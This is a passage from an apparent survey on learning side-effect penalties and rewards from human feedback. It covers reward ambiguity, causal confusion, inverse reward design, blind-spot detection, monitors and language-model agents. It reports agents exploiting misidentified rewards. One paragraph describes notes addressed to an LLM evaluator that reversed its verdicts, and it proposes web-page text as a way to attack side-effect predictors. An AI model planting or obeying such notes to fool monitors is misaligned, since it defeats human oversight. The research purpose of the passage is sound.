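Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, analyse this problem for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features of an action in a state, the reward is $w^\top\phi(s,a)$, and the agent has to learn the weights $w$. A harmful feature has a negative weight. Adding up the features along a route $\xi$, with discounting, gives its total $\Phi(\xi)$. If a person prefers route $\xi^+$ to route $\xi^-$, the weights must satisfy

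$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\xi^+)-\Phi(\xi^-)\big)\ge 0.$$

Each piece of feedback adds one or more such constraints. The weights that satisfy all of them form the feasible region, and its volume measures how much ambiguity remains. The researchers limit the length of the weight vector to 1 to keep the volume finite. They can do this because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't affect the constraints.

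In the first house, every route crosses as many squares of rug as of hallway. Ignoring discounting, the straight route has totals of (4, 4) and the detour has (0, 0). An owner who prefers the detour tells the robot that

$$-4w_{\text{rug}}-4w_{\text{hall}}\ge 0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad w_{\text{rug}}+w_{\text{hall}}\le 0.$$

Half of all possible weights satisfy this. They include the true weights (−10, 0), the mistaken weights (0, −10), and even (−15, 5), which would reward the robot for using hallways. Every other preference in this house gives the same constraint. If the owner states the exact penalty, the robot still learns only that the two weights add up to −10.

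In the second house, the owner prefers four squares of bare hallway to four squares of lounge rug. This adds the constraint $w_{\text{hall}}\ge w_{\text{rug}}$, which halves the region again by ruling out the weights that make a hallway square worse than a rug square.

Let $V_1$ be the span of all the feature differences between routes in the first environment, meaning everything that can be made by scaling and adding those differences. Larian and colleagues prove that if the second environment has a feature difference outside $V_1$, then some wrong weights agree with all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second.

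The proof constructs such weights. It takes a direction $u$ at right angles to everything in $V_1$ and adds a multiple of it to the true weights $w^*$. For every feature difference $\Delta\Phi$ from the first environment,

$$(w^*+\varepsilon u)^\top\Delta\Phi=w^{*\top}\Delta\Phi,$$

so no preference there can reveal the change. In the rug example, $u=(1,-1)$. Adding 10 times this to the true weights (−10, 0) gives (0, −10), which blames the hallway.

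A single environment can still be enough if its layout is varied. A house with one rug in the hallway, another in the lounge and some bare hallway would separate the two explanations. When the researchers sampled 200 small grids, optimal demonstrations narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge in some layouts but left a much larger region in others.

The theorem assumes that every environment has the same features and the same true weights. If one owner has an antique rug and another has a washable mat, and the robot's features label both as "rug", the feedback from the two houses will conflict. Visiting more houses can't resolve the conflict, because the robot has no feature that distinguishes the rug from the mat.

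### Which feedback narrows the region most?

Larian and colleagues tested four kinds of feedback on one small map: demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, corrections and emergency stops. They varied the budget from 1 to 20 pieces of feedback and drew 100 random samples for each setting. Demonstrations left the smallest region at every budget. Comparisons left a much larger region at small budgets but came close to demonstrations at 15 or more pieces. Corrections and emergency stops narrowed the region more slowly, and their effect soon levelled off.

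A demonstration is efficient because the person's chosen action must be at least as good as every alternative in each state along the route. With four possible moves, a ten-step demonstration can give up to 30 constraints, while a comparison gives one.

The researchers prove that, with unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller region than each of the other formats, as long as at least one comparison provides information that the other format can't. A person can compare any two routes, including two bad ones, such as one that crosses four squares of rug and one that crosses eight. Demonstrations don't directly rank bad routes. Corrections compare only routes that start in the same place, and an emergency stop compares stopping with continuing along the same route.

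Demonstrations do well here, although they did worst in the 2022 side-effect experiments. The difference probably lies in how the agent interprets them. Larian and colleagues' agent compares the long-term consequences of turning and going straight on, so it can attribute the person's turn to something further along the straight route, rather than to the step where the person's route departs from its own. This requires a correct model of the map and a demonstrator who always acts optimally.

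### Choosing environments first

To reduce ambiguity with little feedback, Larian and colleagues developed Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). It first lists every constraint that feedback could produce in any of the training environments. It then repeatedly picks the environment that can supply the most uncovered constraints, until all are covered. Finally, it picks individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

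Suppose there are six constraints to cover. House A can supply constraints 1 to 4, house B can supply 3 to 5, and house C can supply 5 and 6. The method picks A for its four constraints and then C for the remaining two. B can supply more constraints than C, but the method never uses it because A already supplies two of its three.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of 50 maps and held out 10 maps from each set. One set consisted of 6-by-6 grids and the other of grids with lava, where the reward had four features: distance to the goal, standing on lava, standing next to lava, and a small penalty per step. They compared the method with uniform teaching, which picks feedback at random across the training maps with the same budget. They measured regret, the average loss in true reward compared with the best possible policy.

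On held-out maps, HSCOT achieved zero regret with all four formats in the plain grids and close to zero in the lava grids. Uniform teaching had higher regret in every case, though its values appear only in bar charts. Averaged over the training and held-out maps in one lava set, HSCOT's regret was zero with three of the formats and 0.188 with emergency stops.

With demonstrations in the plain grids, uniform teaching used more maps than HSCOT (an average of 5.2 versus 4.3) but covered only a small fraction of the constraints. If uniform teaching drew from all 40 training maps, it probably gave only five or six demonstrations, so a larger budget might narrow the gap in coverage. The experiment also doesn't show how much of HSCOT's advantage comes from choosing the maps, because uniform teaching picks both the maps and the feedback at random.

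HSCOT also requires a teacher who already knows the true weights, so a robot can't use it to choose its own questions. Extending it to noisy human feedback remains future work.

These results concern rewards in general, but the same ambiguity affects penalties. An agent that learns only a penalty has fewer weights to learn, because it already knows its task reward. Still, if two features always occur together in the first house, feedback from that house can't determine which one causes the harm. A manufacturer could look for houses where the features occur separately before asking anyone for feedback, because the span of feature differences can be computed from the features and possible routes without knowing the penalties.

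In the lava grids, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons under uniform teaching, because people stop the agent just before it enters lava, while two random routes rarely differ in their contact with lava. Asking for emergency stops may also work better than asking for comparisons for other rare harms.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

Testing the model on held-out feedback can fail to reveal ambiguity, which makes the ambiguity a more serious problem. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They study causal confusion, in which a model relies on something that merely correlates with the true cause in its training data.

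The researchers used three simulated robot tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated routes by adding varying amounts of random behaviour to a skilled policy, and a program chose the better route in each pair according to the true reward. A neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons, and an agent then trained on that reward. The test used 1,770 comparisons between 60 separate routes.

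| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The agent's bad behaviour also scored higher under the learned reward than the behaviour of an agent trained on the true reward, so the agent had successfully optimised a reward that was wrong. In the feeding task, nearly all the training routes approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. In the reaching task, speed correlated slightly with reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun.

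The large number of comparisons comes from only 324 routes, which form exactly 52,326 pairs. Comparing the same routes in more ways doesn't add new kinds of behaviour, just as more labels from the first house don't add examples with a rug in the lounge.

Removing irrelevant features helped in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the network had misused a relevant feature. Some kinds of noise in the preferences made the agent's behaviour far worse without lowering test accuracy. Penalising the agent for leaving the region covered by the training data made performance even worse, because the agent exploited the penalty term too.

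*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024), a later paper on learning from fixed recordings, connects this problem to goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent pursues a goal that fitted its training but is wrong in the test environment. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

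A side-effect model is less prone to the most extreme of these failures. A forest averages its training labels, so its predictions stay between 0 and 10, and the agent can't earn an ever-higher reward by spinning faster. But the agent can still choose a harmful route that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless, even in the first house.

Saisubramanian warns that aggregate accuracy can hide unsafe behaviour of this kind. She adds that when an agent misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether the cause is what it learned or how it planned.

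### Checking what the agent has learned

*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a method in which a person checks the agent's reasoning while it learns. In the paper's example, a car learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. The car may learn to stop only when a person and a dog are both present, and fail to stop for a dog alone.

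The agent starts with a dataset of ranked routes and estimates how probable different reward functions are. It then repeats these steps:

1. It takes the most probable reward function and explains its predictions in selected states from the dataset. Each explanation gives the predicted reward and the influence of each feature.
2. The person approves or rejects each explanation.
3. For each rejected explanation, the person supplies the correct one or chooses between it and an alternative based on another plausible reward function.
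4. The agent updates its probabilities and tries again, until the person approves every explanation.

In the first house, the robot might explain a penalty of 10 in the hallway by giving the hallway a weight of 10 and the rug a weight of 0. The owner can reject these weights without seeing a rug in another room. The theorem about single environments allows this because it covers only preferences between routes that are possible in the house, whereas the owner is judging the weights themselves.

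The researchers tested three ways of measuring a feature's influence. One is the gradient, which measures how the reward changes when the feature changes. For a weighted sum, the gradient is the list of weights, so one correct explanation would reveal the whole reward. But someone who could give that explanation could have written down the weights at the start.

Choosing between two explanations is more realistic. If the explanations are random, each choice halves the feasible region on average, so seven choices would remove about 99% of it. The researchers caution that real explanations may not be random.

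A saliency map uses the size of the gradient but drops the sign, so it can show that dogs matter without showing whether the car should avoid them. LIME, the third method, fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions for states near a given state. It would probably suit a random forest better than gradients would, because a forest's predictions change in jumps.

The researchers tested the method in five simulated domains, using test maps with different starting states and locations for the risky areas. The table gives the average reward on the test maps for an agent that learned from ranked routes alone, one that also learned from choices between gradient explanations, and, in the last column, one that knows the true reward.

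| Domain | Problem in the training data | Routes only | With explanations | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WaterWorld | Water always in the same places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | Dogs always with people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | No lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | Good phone reception on accident-prone roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | Coins and enemies always the same colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

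WaterWorld closely resembles the rug example because the agent can't tell whether the surface or the location is bad. When it learned from routes alone, it often treated the location as bad. More routes from the same source stopped improving accuracy after 128 routes in the domains where the reward was a weighted sum, and after 1,024 in the others. The explanation method used 64 choices between explanations in the weighted-sum domains and 256 in the others.

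The form of the explanation made a large difference. In DogWalk, saliency maps led to an average reward of −15.6, much worse than with no explanations. The researchers attribute this to the missing sign.

They don't report any tests with human participants. An owner would have to understand the explanations and judge them correctly, but someone with a false belief about what causes the harm could approve the wrong explanation.

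### What have the side-effect papers tested?

Papers on side effects often claim that their models generalise to unseen situations, but mostly test them on new states or new routes. The table compares these tests with the closest ones from work on rewards.

| Work | What the agent learned | What was new in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2022 | Penalty for each action | Unlabelled states |
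| Srivastava and colleagues, 2023 | Category of harm for a route | Trajectories in the same domain |
| Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024 | Severity of each action | Unlabelled states |
| Reddy and colleagues, 2019 | Reward, including harm | Starting point closer to a trap |
| Mahmud and colleagues, 2023 | Reward | Starting states and locations of risky areas |
| Larian and colleagues, 2026 | Reward weights | Whole maps |

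It is not known whether a side-effect model trained in one environment works in another. The 2022 experiments averaged results over five versions of each grid, which doesn't show transfer. To test transfer, the agent would have to collect its labels on some versions and plan on others.

Even that test would reveal little on the box-pushing grids. Because the forest doesn't receive the location, a correct model will work on every version if the penalties for each surface stay the same. Leaving out the location also avoids the confusion between rugs and hallways.

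In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's 2021 experiments on environment shaping, the state in the box-pushing task recorded the robot's coordinates and whether it was pushing the box, but not the surface. A model trained on those features couldn't transfer to a house with a different layout.

A more informative experiment would give the model both the surface and the room, with rugs only in hallways during training and in other rooms during the test. The researchers could then compare training on 500 labels from one house with training on 100 labels from each of five differently furnished houses. If the ambiguity matters as much in practice as in theory, the labels from five houses should lead to less harm in a sixth house.

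## What should the agent do when it meets something no feedback covered?

A side-effect model returns a penalty for every input, including objects absent from its training data. Suppose all the labels concern rugs and bare boards, and the robot comes to a strip of wet paint. The model's features record whether a surface is a rug and whether it is paint, and bare boards count as neither. The entry for paint was "no" in every training row, so no tree in the forest learned to use it. Every tree therefore treats the paint like bare boards, and the forest predicts a penalty of 0.

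That prediction results from how the designer happened to code the surfaces. With a third entry for bare boards, about half the trees would split on "Is it bare?" instead, and the forest would predict about 5. The disagreement between the trees would then give some warning. With the original two entries, all the trees predict 0, so the robot would seem certain about a surface on which it has no feedback. Methods that count every unjudged action as safe, as in Anand and Saisubramanian's worked example, have the same problem, because they give an action with no feedback the same number as an action judged harmless.

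If the features are few and discrete, the robot can keep a list of the combinations people have judged and flag any other. This is harder with camera images, where almost every input is new, and impossible if the robot has no feature for paint and registers painted boards as bare. After flagging a new combination, the robot still has to decide whether to cross the painted boards.

### A written reward as evidence

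*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a designer who tests a robot on maps of grass and dirt. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava, which she never considered. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

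But her maps contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on them. The written reward is therefore evidence of her preferences about grass and dirt, but not about lava.

Formally, the reward for a trajectory $\xi$ is again a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top\phi(\xi)$. The designer wants the weights $w^*$ but writes $\tilde w$. The method assumes that she is likely to write a reward if the behaviour it produces in the training environment $\tilde M$ scores well on what she really wants:

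$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature total of that behaviour, and a higher $\beta$ means that she is better at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, a probability for each possible true reward given the one she wrote:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

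$P(w)$ is the robot's prior belief, and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the numerator's exponential over every reward she could have written.

Without lava in training, the feature total for lava is zero whatever reward she writes. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, and affects neither. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns about grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start. In the same way, no number of judgements about the side effects on rugs and boards changes the prior for paint.

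Calculating $\tilde Z$ exactly requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the behaviour produced by the written reward as if the designer had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers her goal from those demonstrations.

### From a range of penalties to a decision

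Suppose three equally likely hypotheses put the penalty for crossing the paint at 0, 0 and 10. Crossing saves five steps, and one unit of penalty matters as much as one step. Whether the robot crosses depends on how it combines the hypotheses.

| Value used for the paint | Cost of crossing | Extra cost of going round | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forest's prediction | 0 | 5 | Cross |
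| Average of the hypotheses | 3.3 | 5 | Cross |
| Worst case | 10 | 5 | Go round |

An agent that plans with the average penalty ignores its uncertainty, because it makes the same decision it would make if it knew the penalty was 3.3. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this approach. A designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the robot combines them into one posterior. Adding environments leaves fewer terrains unknown, but the robot still values any terrain absent from all of them at the prior's average.

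Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case instead. Their robot draws a set of weights $\{w_i\}$ from the posterior and chooses

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

This is one form of risk-averse planning, which gives up some expected reward to avoid outcomes that might be very bad. How cautious the agent is depends partly on the number of samples. If a disastrous hypothesis has a probability of 1%, a set of 10 samples will include it about 10% of the time, and a set of 500 will almost always include it.

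The robot can take the worst case once for the whole route or separately for each step. Suppose a route crosses paint and gravel, and either could carry a penalty of 10, but no hypothesis penalises both. The worst case for the whole route is 10, while adding up the worst case for each step gives 20. The stepwise version is more pessimistic, but it worked substantially better in the researchers' tests. They suspect this is because one sample only has to capture the worst case for one terrain, rather than every terrain at once.

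Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose route A is better than route B by 3 under one hypothesis and worse by 1 under another. If the designer measures both routes relative to B, the worst case is −1 for A and 0 for B, so the robot picks B. If the designer measures them relative to A, the worst case is 0 for A and −3 for B, so the robot picks A. Using the robot's starting state as the reference makes it tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the average behaviour from training as the reference worked best in the tests, probably because the new maps still had routes much like the old ones. A penalty for side effects avoids much of this difficulty because zero always means no harm.

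### The lava experiment

The researchers tested the method on grid maps and measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the written reward didn't use it properly. A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning reliably avoided it. The paper shows the rates in bar charts without giving the numbers.

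A harder version replaced the terrain features with 50 sensor readings per cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer collected 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and targets and fitted a reward to the readings. The results were essentially the same as in the simple version, even though nothing in the robot's data was labelled "lava".

Both robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it could label a lava cell as a target. This version most resembles the side-effect models in earlier sections, which receive a type of surface rather than raw readings.

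The test also measured only contact with lava. A robot that avoided all unfamiliar terrain would get a perfect score, and so would one that never moved. The experiment is good evidence that the method avoids unknown dangers in simple maps, but it doesn't show how many harmless places the robot would also avoid.

Another limit is that the method works only if some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no weighted sum would. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) drops this restriction and allows any set of rewards for which the robot can approximate a posterior.

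### Uncertainty in learned costs

Work from 2025 and 2026 builds uncertainty into learned costs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) includes a theoretical extension in which the agent learns a cost function and a calibrated estimate of its uncertainty about each prediction. According to the paper, the agent can then explore safely, and its average loss shrinks towards zero over time. The proof assumes a smooth cost function, which roughly means that similar situations have similar costs. Wet paint that looks almost like dry boards would violate this assumption.

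*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains language models with a penalty based on both the average and the standard deviation of a learned cost. For the three hypotheses, a penalty of the average plus one standard deviation would be $3.3+4.7=8$, so the robot would go round. However, the standard deviation in that paper measures how much the predicted cost varies between responses, not how uncertain the cost model is. A model that assigns zero cost to everything unfamiliar would produce no spread across unfamiliar responses.

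The acceptable amount of harm can also be uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both the cost function and its limit from people's preferences, so an error in either could allow harm that people would reject.

### When the agent can't tell that anything is new

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) describes a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, its features make an ambulance look the same as a large white car, so it drives on confidently instead of pulling over. Checking for unfamiliar inputs doesn't help, because the car saw large white cars in training.

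An observation is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks like that observation. The agent can't find blind spots by itself, so it gets feedback in the real world and trains a classifier to predict them elsewhere. This works only if the errors correlate with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour.

An acceptable label is weak evidence of safety. If 5% of the vehicles that look like large white cars are ambulances, there is a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) that ten encounters include none. A majority vote would be worse still, since it would ignore a single ambulance among ten vehicles. The method therefore uses the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a standard way to combine unreliable labels. For an observation with $n_0$ acceptable and $n_1$ unacceptable labels, it estimates

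$$P(\text{blind spot})=\frac{\alpha(1-q)^{n_0}q^{n_1}}{\alpha(1-q)^{n_0}q^{n_1}+(1-\alpha)(1-p)^{n_0}p^{n_1}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of observations that are blind spots, $q$ is the chance that a blind spot is labelled unacceptable, and $p$ is the chance that a safe observation is. The algorithm estimates all three from the labels by expectation-maximisation, which also trains the finite state controllers.

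With corrections, $p$ is zero because the person objects only to unacceptable actions, so one objection proves a blind spot. For demonstrations, $p$ is above zero because a mismatch can also occur when both actions are good. If $\alpha=0.2$, $q=0.3$ and $p=0.1$, an observation with four matches and one mismatch has only a 22% chance of being a blind spot.

Blind spots are also rare. If they make up 2% of the observations, a classifier that always predicts "safe" is 98% accurate but finds none of them. To prevent this, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples until both classes are the same size, then train a random forest. The repetition makes the forest predict too many blind spots, so they set aside 30% of the data and adjust the threshold until the share of blind spots predicted in that data matches the estimated share.

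### Does asking in predicted blind spots help?

The researchers tested the method on two video games, with a program providing the feedback. In one, a bird flies between pipes and has to stay low near copper ones, but the agent can't tell copper from steel. The agent follows its original policy except where the classifier predicts a blind spot, and there it asks for the best action. The table gives the agent's reward and how often it asked. A strict teacher accepts only the best action, while a lenient one rejects only serious mistakes.

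| Source of the classifier's labels | Reward, strict | Asked, strict | Reward, lenient | Asked, lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None: always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| None: never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Demonstrations, then review of mismatches | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |

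With corrections from a lenient teacher, the agent closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, while asking only 14% of the time. Its reward was still strongly negative, so it made many serious mistakes.

Better labels could also make the result worse. After the demonstrations, a lenient teacher reviewed each mismatch and confirmed that many of the agent's early actions were acceptable. The agent then stopped asking in those places, flew high into situations that no demonstration had covered, and did worse than an agent that never asked.

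An agent that can tell which situations are more dangerous can still act badly if it misjudges how many are dangerous. In the other game, where the agent must catch good fruit and avoid bad fruit that looks identical, demonstrations from an imperfect player made it much easier to separate blind spots from safe observations. But the method underestimated the share of blind spots, so the agent asked 15% of the time instead of 29%, and its reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7. The reward improved when a third of the feedback budget went to expert demonstrations, used to estimate the share, and the rest to imperfect ones. The comparison used 50,000 labels, far more than an owner would provide.

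Corrections don't cover the most dangerous states, because the teacher steers the agent away before it reaches them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues fill this gap by learning how the game responds to actions and copying each "unacceptable" label to the states the agent would probably have reached next. With these extra labels, the agent did about as well as one that had collected data by encountering the danger.

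The person who answers may also miss things. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that learns where the agent and the person each tend to make mistakes, and uses this to decide which of them should be in control. The method first looks for features that the person uses and the agent lacks, so it also addresses the cause of the blind spot.

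### Interrupting the task

A monitor can catch some harms that no prediction covered. Saisubramanian describes a 2022 system by Svegliato and colleagues that continuously monitors an agent's task for safety violations. When it detects one, it chooses an action that recovers quickly while interfering with the task as little as possible. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, an earlier paper by Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, presents a method that alternates between a main decision process and a set of exception handlers, each for one type of unexpected situation.

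For the robot with the paint, a rear camera might detect a trail behind the wheels, and a handler could stop the robot and call someone. The monitor only needs to detect that the floor has changed, so it doesn't need a feature for paint. The first square is already spoiled when the monitor detects the change, so monitoring can only limit the damage from immediate side effects. It works better for history-dependent ones, such as a path worn into a lawn, because stopping early can prevent the harm altogether.

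Most monitors check whether the plan still works, so they can miss a trail of paint that a robot leaves on the way to its goal. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* therefore proposes monitors that also track which side effects have occurred or might occur. *StepSafe* (2026) checks each action before it happens and decides whether to continue, ask or stop. It also records the earliest evidence for its decision, so a person can check whether an interruption was justified. Timing also matters, and *PASTABench* (2026) evaluates monitors by the first step at which they interrupt a task.

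### The cost of caution

The main objection to avoiding whatever is unfamiliar is that most new things are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Suppose a household robot meets 100 unfamiliar patches of floor, five of which carry a penalty of 10 each if crossed. Crossing every patch would bring a total penalty of 50, while going round every patch, at five steps each and a penalty of 1 per step, would bring 500. An owner would probably switch off the cautious robot long before it had avoided all five harmful patches.

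A robot that always goes round gets no feedback that could correct it, but asking a question can resolve the uncertainty. With the three hypotheses about the paint, a robot that knew the answer would cross without penalty two times out of three and otherwise take the five-step detour. Its average penalty, measured in steps, would be 1.7, compared with 3.3 for a robot that plans with the average and 5 for one that always goes round. Asking could therefore reduce the penalty by up to 1.7 steps for the robot that plans with the average and 3.3 for the one that always goes round, even if the robot only has to pass once. If the 100 patches consist of ten recognisable types, ten questions are enough for all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions like these to be essential.

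When nobody is available to answer, the designer can limit the agent's caution. Slack caps the time a robot can lose to detours, and the robot can ignore hypotheses below a set probability instead of planning for the worst one. For blind spots, the designer can lower the threshold for asking where mistakes are serious and raise it where they are minor. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, let the agent weigh a state's estimated safety against its expected reward, so it can accept some potentially unsafe steps when the reward is high enough. This trade-off is reasonable for minor harm, such as a stain on a mat, but it relies on the safety estimate being meaningful in an unfamiliar state, where the agent has the least evidence for it.

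## Do these methods carry over to agents built on language models?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to pursue a goal. Like the robot with the box, it can complete its task and still do damage. For example, a shopping agent might buy the right phone case and also sign its user up for a monthly subscription.

The agent's state is the text and images it receives, such as a conversation, a file or a web page. Its actions are tool calls, such as clicking a button or overwriting a file. No short list of features determines an action's harm, so the predictor is usually another language model that takes the state and the proposed action directly as input.

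The first two steps of the method largely carry over. People can judge an agent's click just as they can judge a robot's push across a rug, and a language model can replace the random forest that learns from their labels. The planning step changes most. The robot's planner has the transition probabilities, so it can compute a new route with a low predicted penalty. A language-model agent has no such probabilities for the web. Designers instead use the prediction to interrupt the agent, by pausing it, undoing an action or adding a warning to its text, and they can't calculate in advance how it will respond.

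### Predicting what a click will do

Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, collected human labels for 4,939 actions on 193 websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something, and gave each action one of three labels:

- **Safe:** the effects are trivial and easy to undo, as when someone types a review without submitting it.
- **Low risk:** the effects are minor, reversible and limited to the user, as when someone adds an item to a cart.
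- **High risk:** the effects are significant or irreversible, or may affect other people, as when someone posts a review or sends an email.

The annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise judge its effects. Any action they left unlabelled on a page counted as safe, so an unsafe action they missed could be mislabelled, although three reviewers checked the data.

The predictor receives the page, the proposed action and the written definitions of the labels. Zheng and colleagues trained several predictors on 1,982 actions from 115 websites. One was based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open model that reads screenshots. The table gives its results in per cent before and after training.

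| Test actions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | High-risk actions found before | High-risk actions found after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New actions, familiar websites | 39.0 | 86.7 | 20.2 | 83.2 |
| New websites, familiar domains | 42.8 | 87.8 | 21.1 | 90.2 |
| Rarely visited websites | 26.6 | 84.6 | 14.0 | 86.0 |
| New domains (social and entertainment) | 38.3 | 75.2 | 22.3 | 66.8 |

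The trained model did as well on new websites as on familiar ones. This is better evidence of transfer to new environments than any of the side-effect experiments on grids provide. Training on 115 websites probably helped by reducing the ambiguity that comes from learning in a single environment.

In new domains, however, the model missed a third of the high-risk actions. If an agent attempts three such actions there, and the misses are independent, the model has a 70% chance of missing at least one. A smaller model that read only the page's text was less accurate overall (68.4%) but caught more of the high-risk actions (76.5%).

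The trained models also raised false alarms. They often rated a "Checkout" button as high risk, although clicking it doesn't necessarily place an order. They made the same mistake with the intermediate steps of a passport application, where nothing takes effect until the agent submits the form.

A more basic limitation is that the predictor doesn't receive the user's request, so it rates posting a public review as high risk even if the user asked for it. Like an impact penalty, it estimates how much an action changes, not whether anyone minds. Zheng and colleagues leave that judgement to the user, who can approve, reject or revise each flagged action. They didn't test what happens when an agent and its user act on the warnings.

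Zheng and colleagues compare their dataset with seven earlier ones. Only one of these, *Interaction to Impact*, labels the impact of individual actions. It contains 1,439 actions on mobile devices.

### Finding side effects in completed runs

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) addresses a question closer to the definition of a side effect. Six experts reviewed 1,302 completed runs by web agents and judged whether the agent had taken unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects. An agent that bought several irrelevant products along with the right one would count, even though it had completed its task.

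The researchers then tested whether a language model could reproduce these judgements. They report side-effect results for four versions of GPT-4o mini, each given different information about the final page. The versions flagged between 32% and 76% of the runs with side effects, but only about 7% of the runs they flagged had one. These percentages are consistent with a test set in which 72 of 1,106 runs (6.5%) had side effects. If this was the test set, the model did little better than flagging runs at random.

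Unlike a random forest, a language model used as a predictor may also follow instructions contained in the text it judges. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested this on ordinary question answering by adding a note addressed to the evaluator to each wrong answer. The note reversed 49% of one model's previously correct verdicts and none of another's. Anyone who can add text to a web page could try the same attack on a side-effect predictor that reads it.

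### Learning a rule from good and bad examples

Labelling thousands of actions takes a lot of work, and a single rule, such as "do not reveal private data", might cover many of them. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning such rules from examples of good and bad behaviour. In one pair of examples, the good conversation gives the capital of France correctly, and the bad one gives the wrong city and insults the user. The method would learn a reward for the task and a separate cost for each kind of violation, then train the agent to earn the reward while keeping the costs below set limits.

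The experiment is much simpler than this proposal. An agent crosses a 5-by-5 grid with one dangerous room, and receives a sentence naming the room it is in. The learned constraint is a table of 100 probabilities, one for each of the four moves in each of the 25 rooms, so it contains no rule in words. Training treats every move in a bad example as a violation, including the harmless ones.

The researchers simulated a change in the environment by adding a second dangerous room partway through training. Training continued with new examples that took this room into account, so they didn't test the constraint outside its training distribution. The table couldn't have passed such a test, because learning about one room doesn't change the table's entries for any other.

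After the change, the agent with the learned constraint averaged 1.5 violations, compared with 2.6 for an agent without one. A version based on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations, but this is weak evidence of safety because it reached the goal safely only 20% of the time. With a handwritten constraint, the same model succeeded 90% of the time and had very few violations.

### Why acting on an accurate warning can do harm

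Even an accurate predictor can make an agent worse. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a small language model that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. They trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its run, without having people judge the steps.

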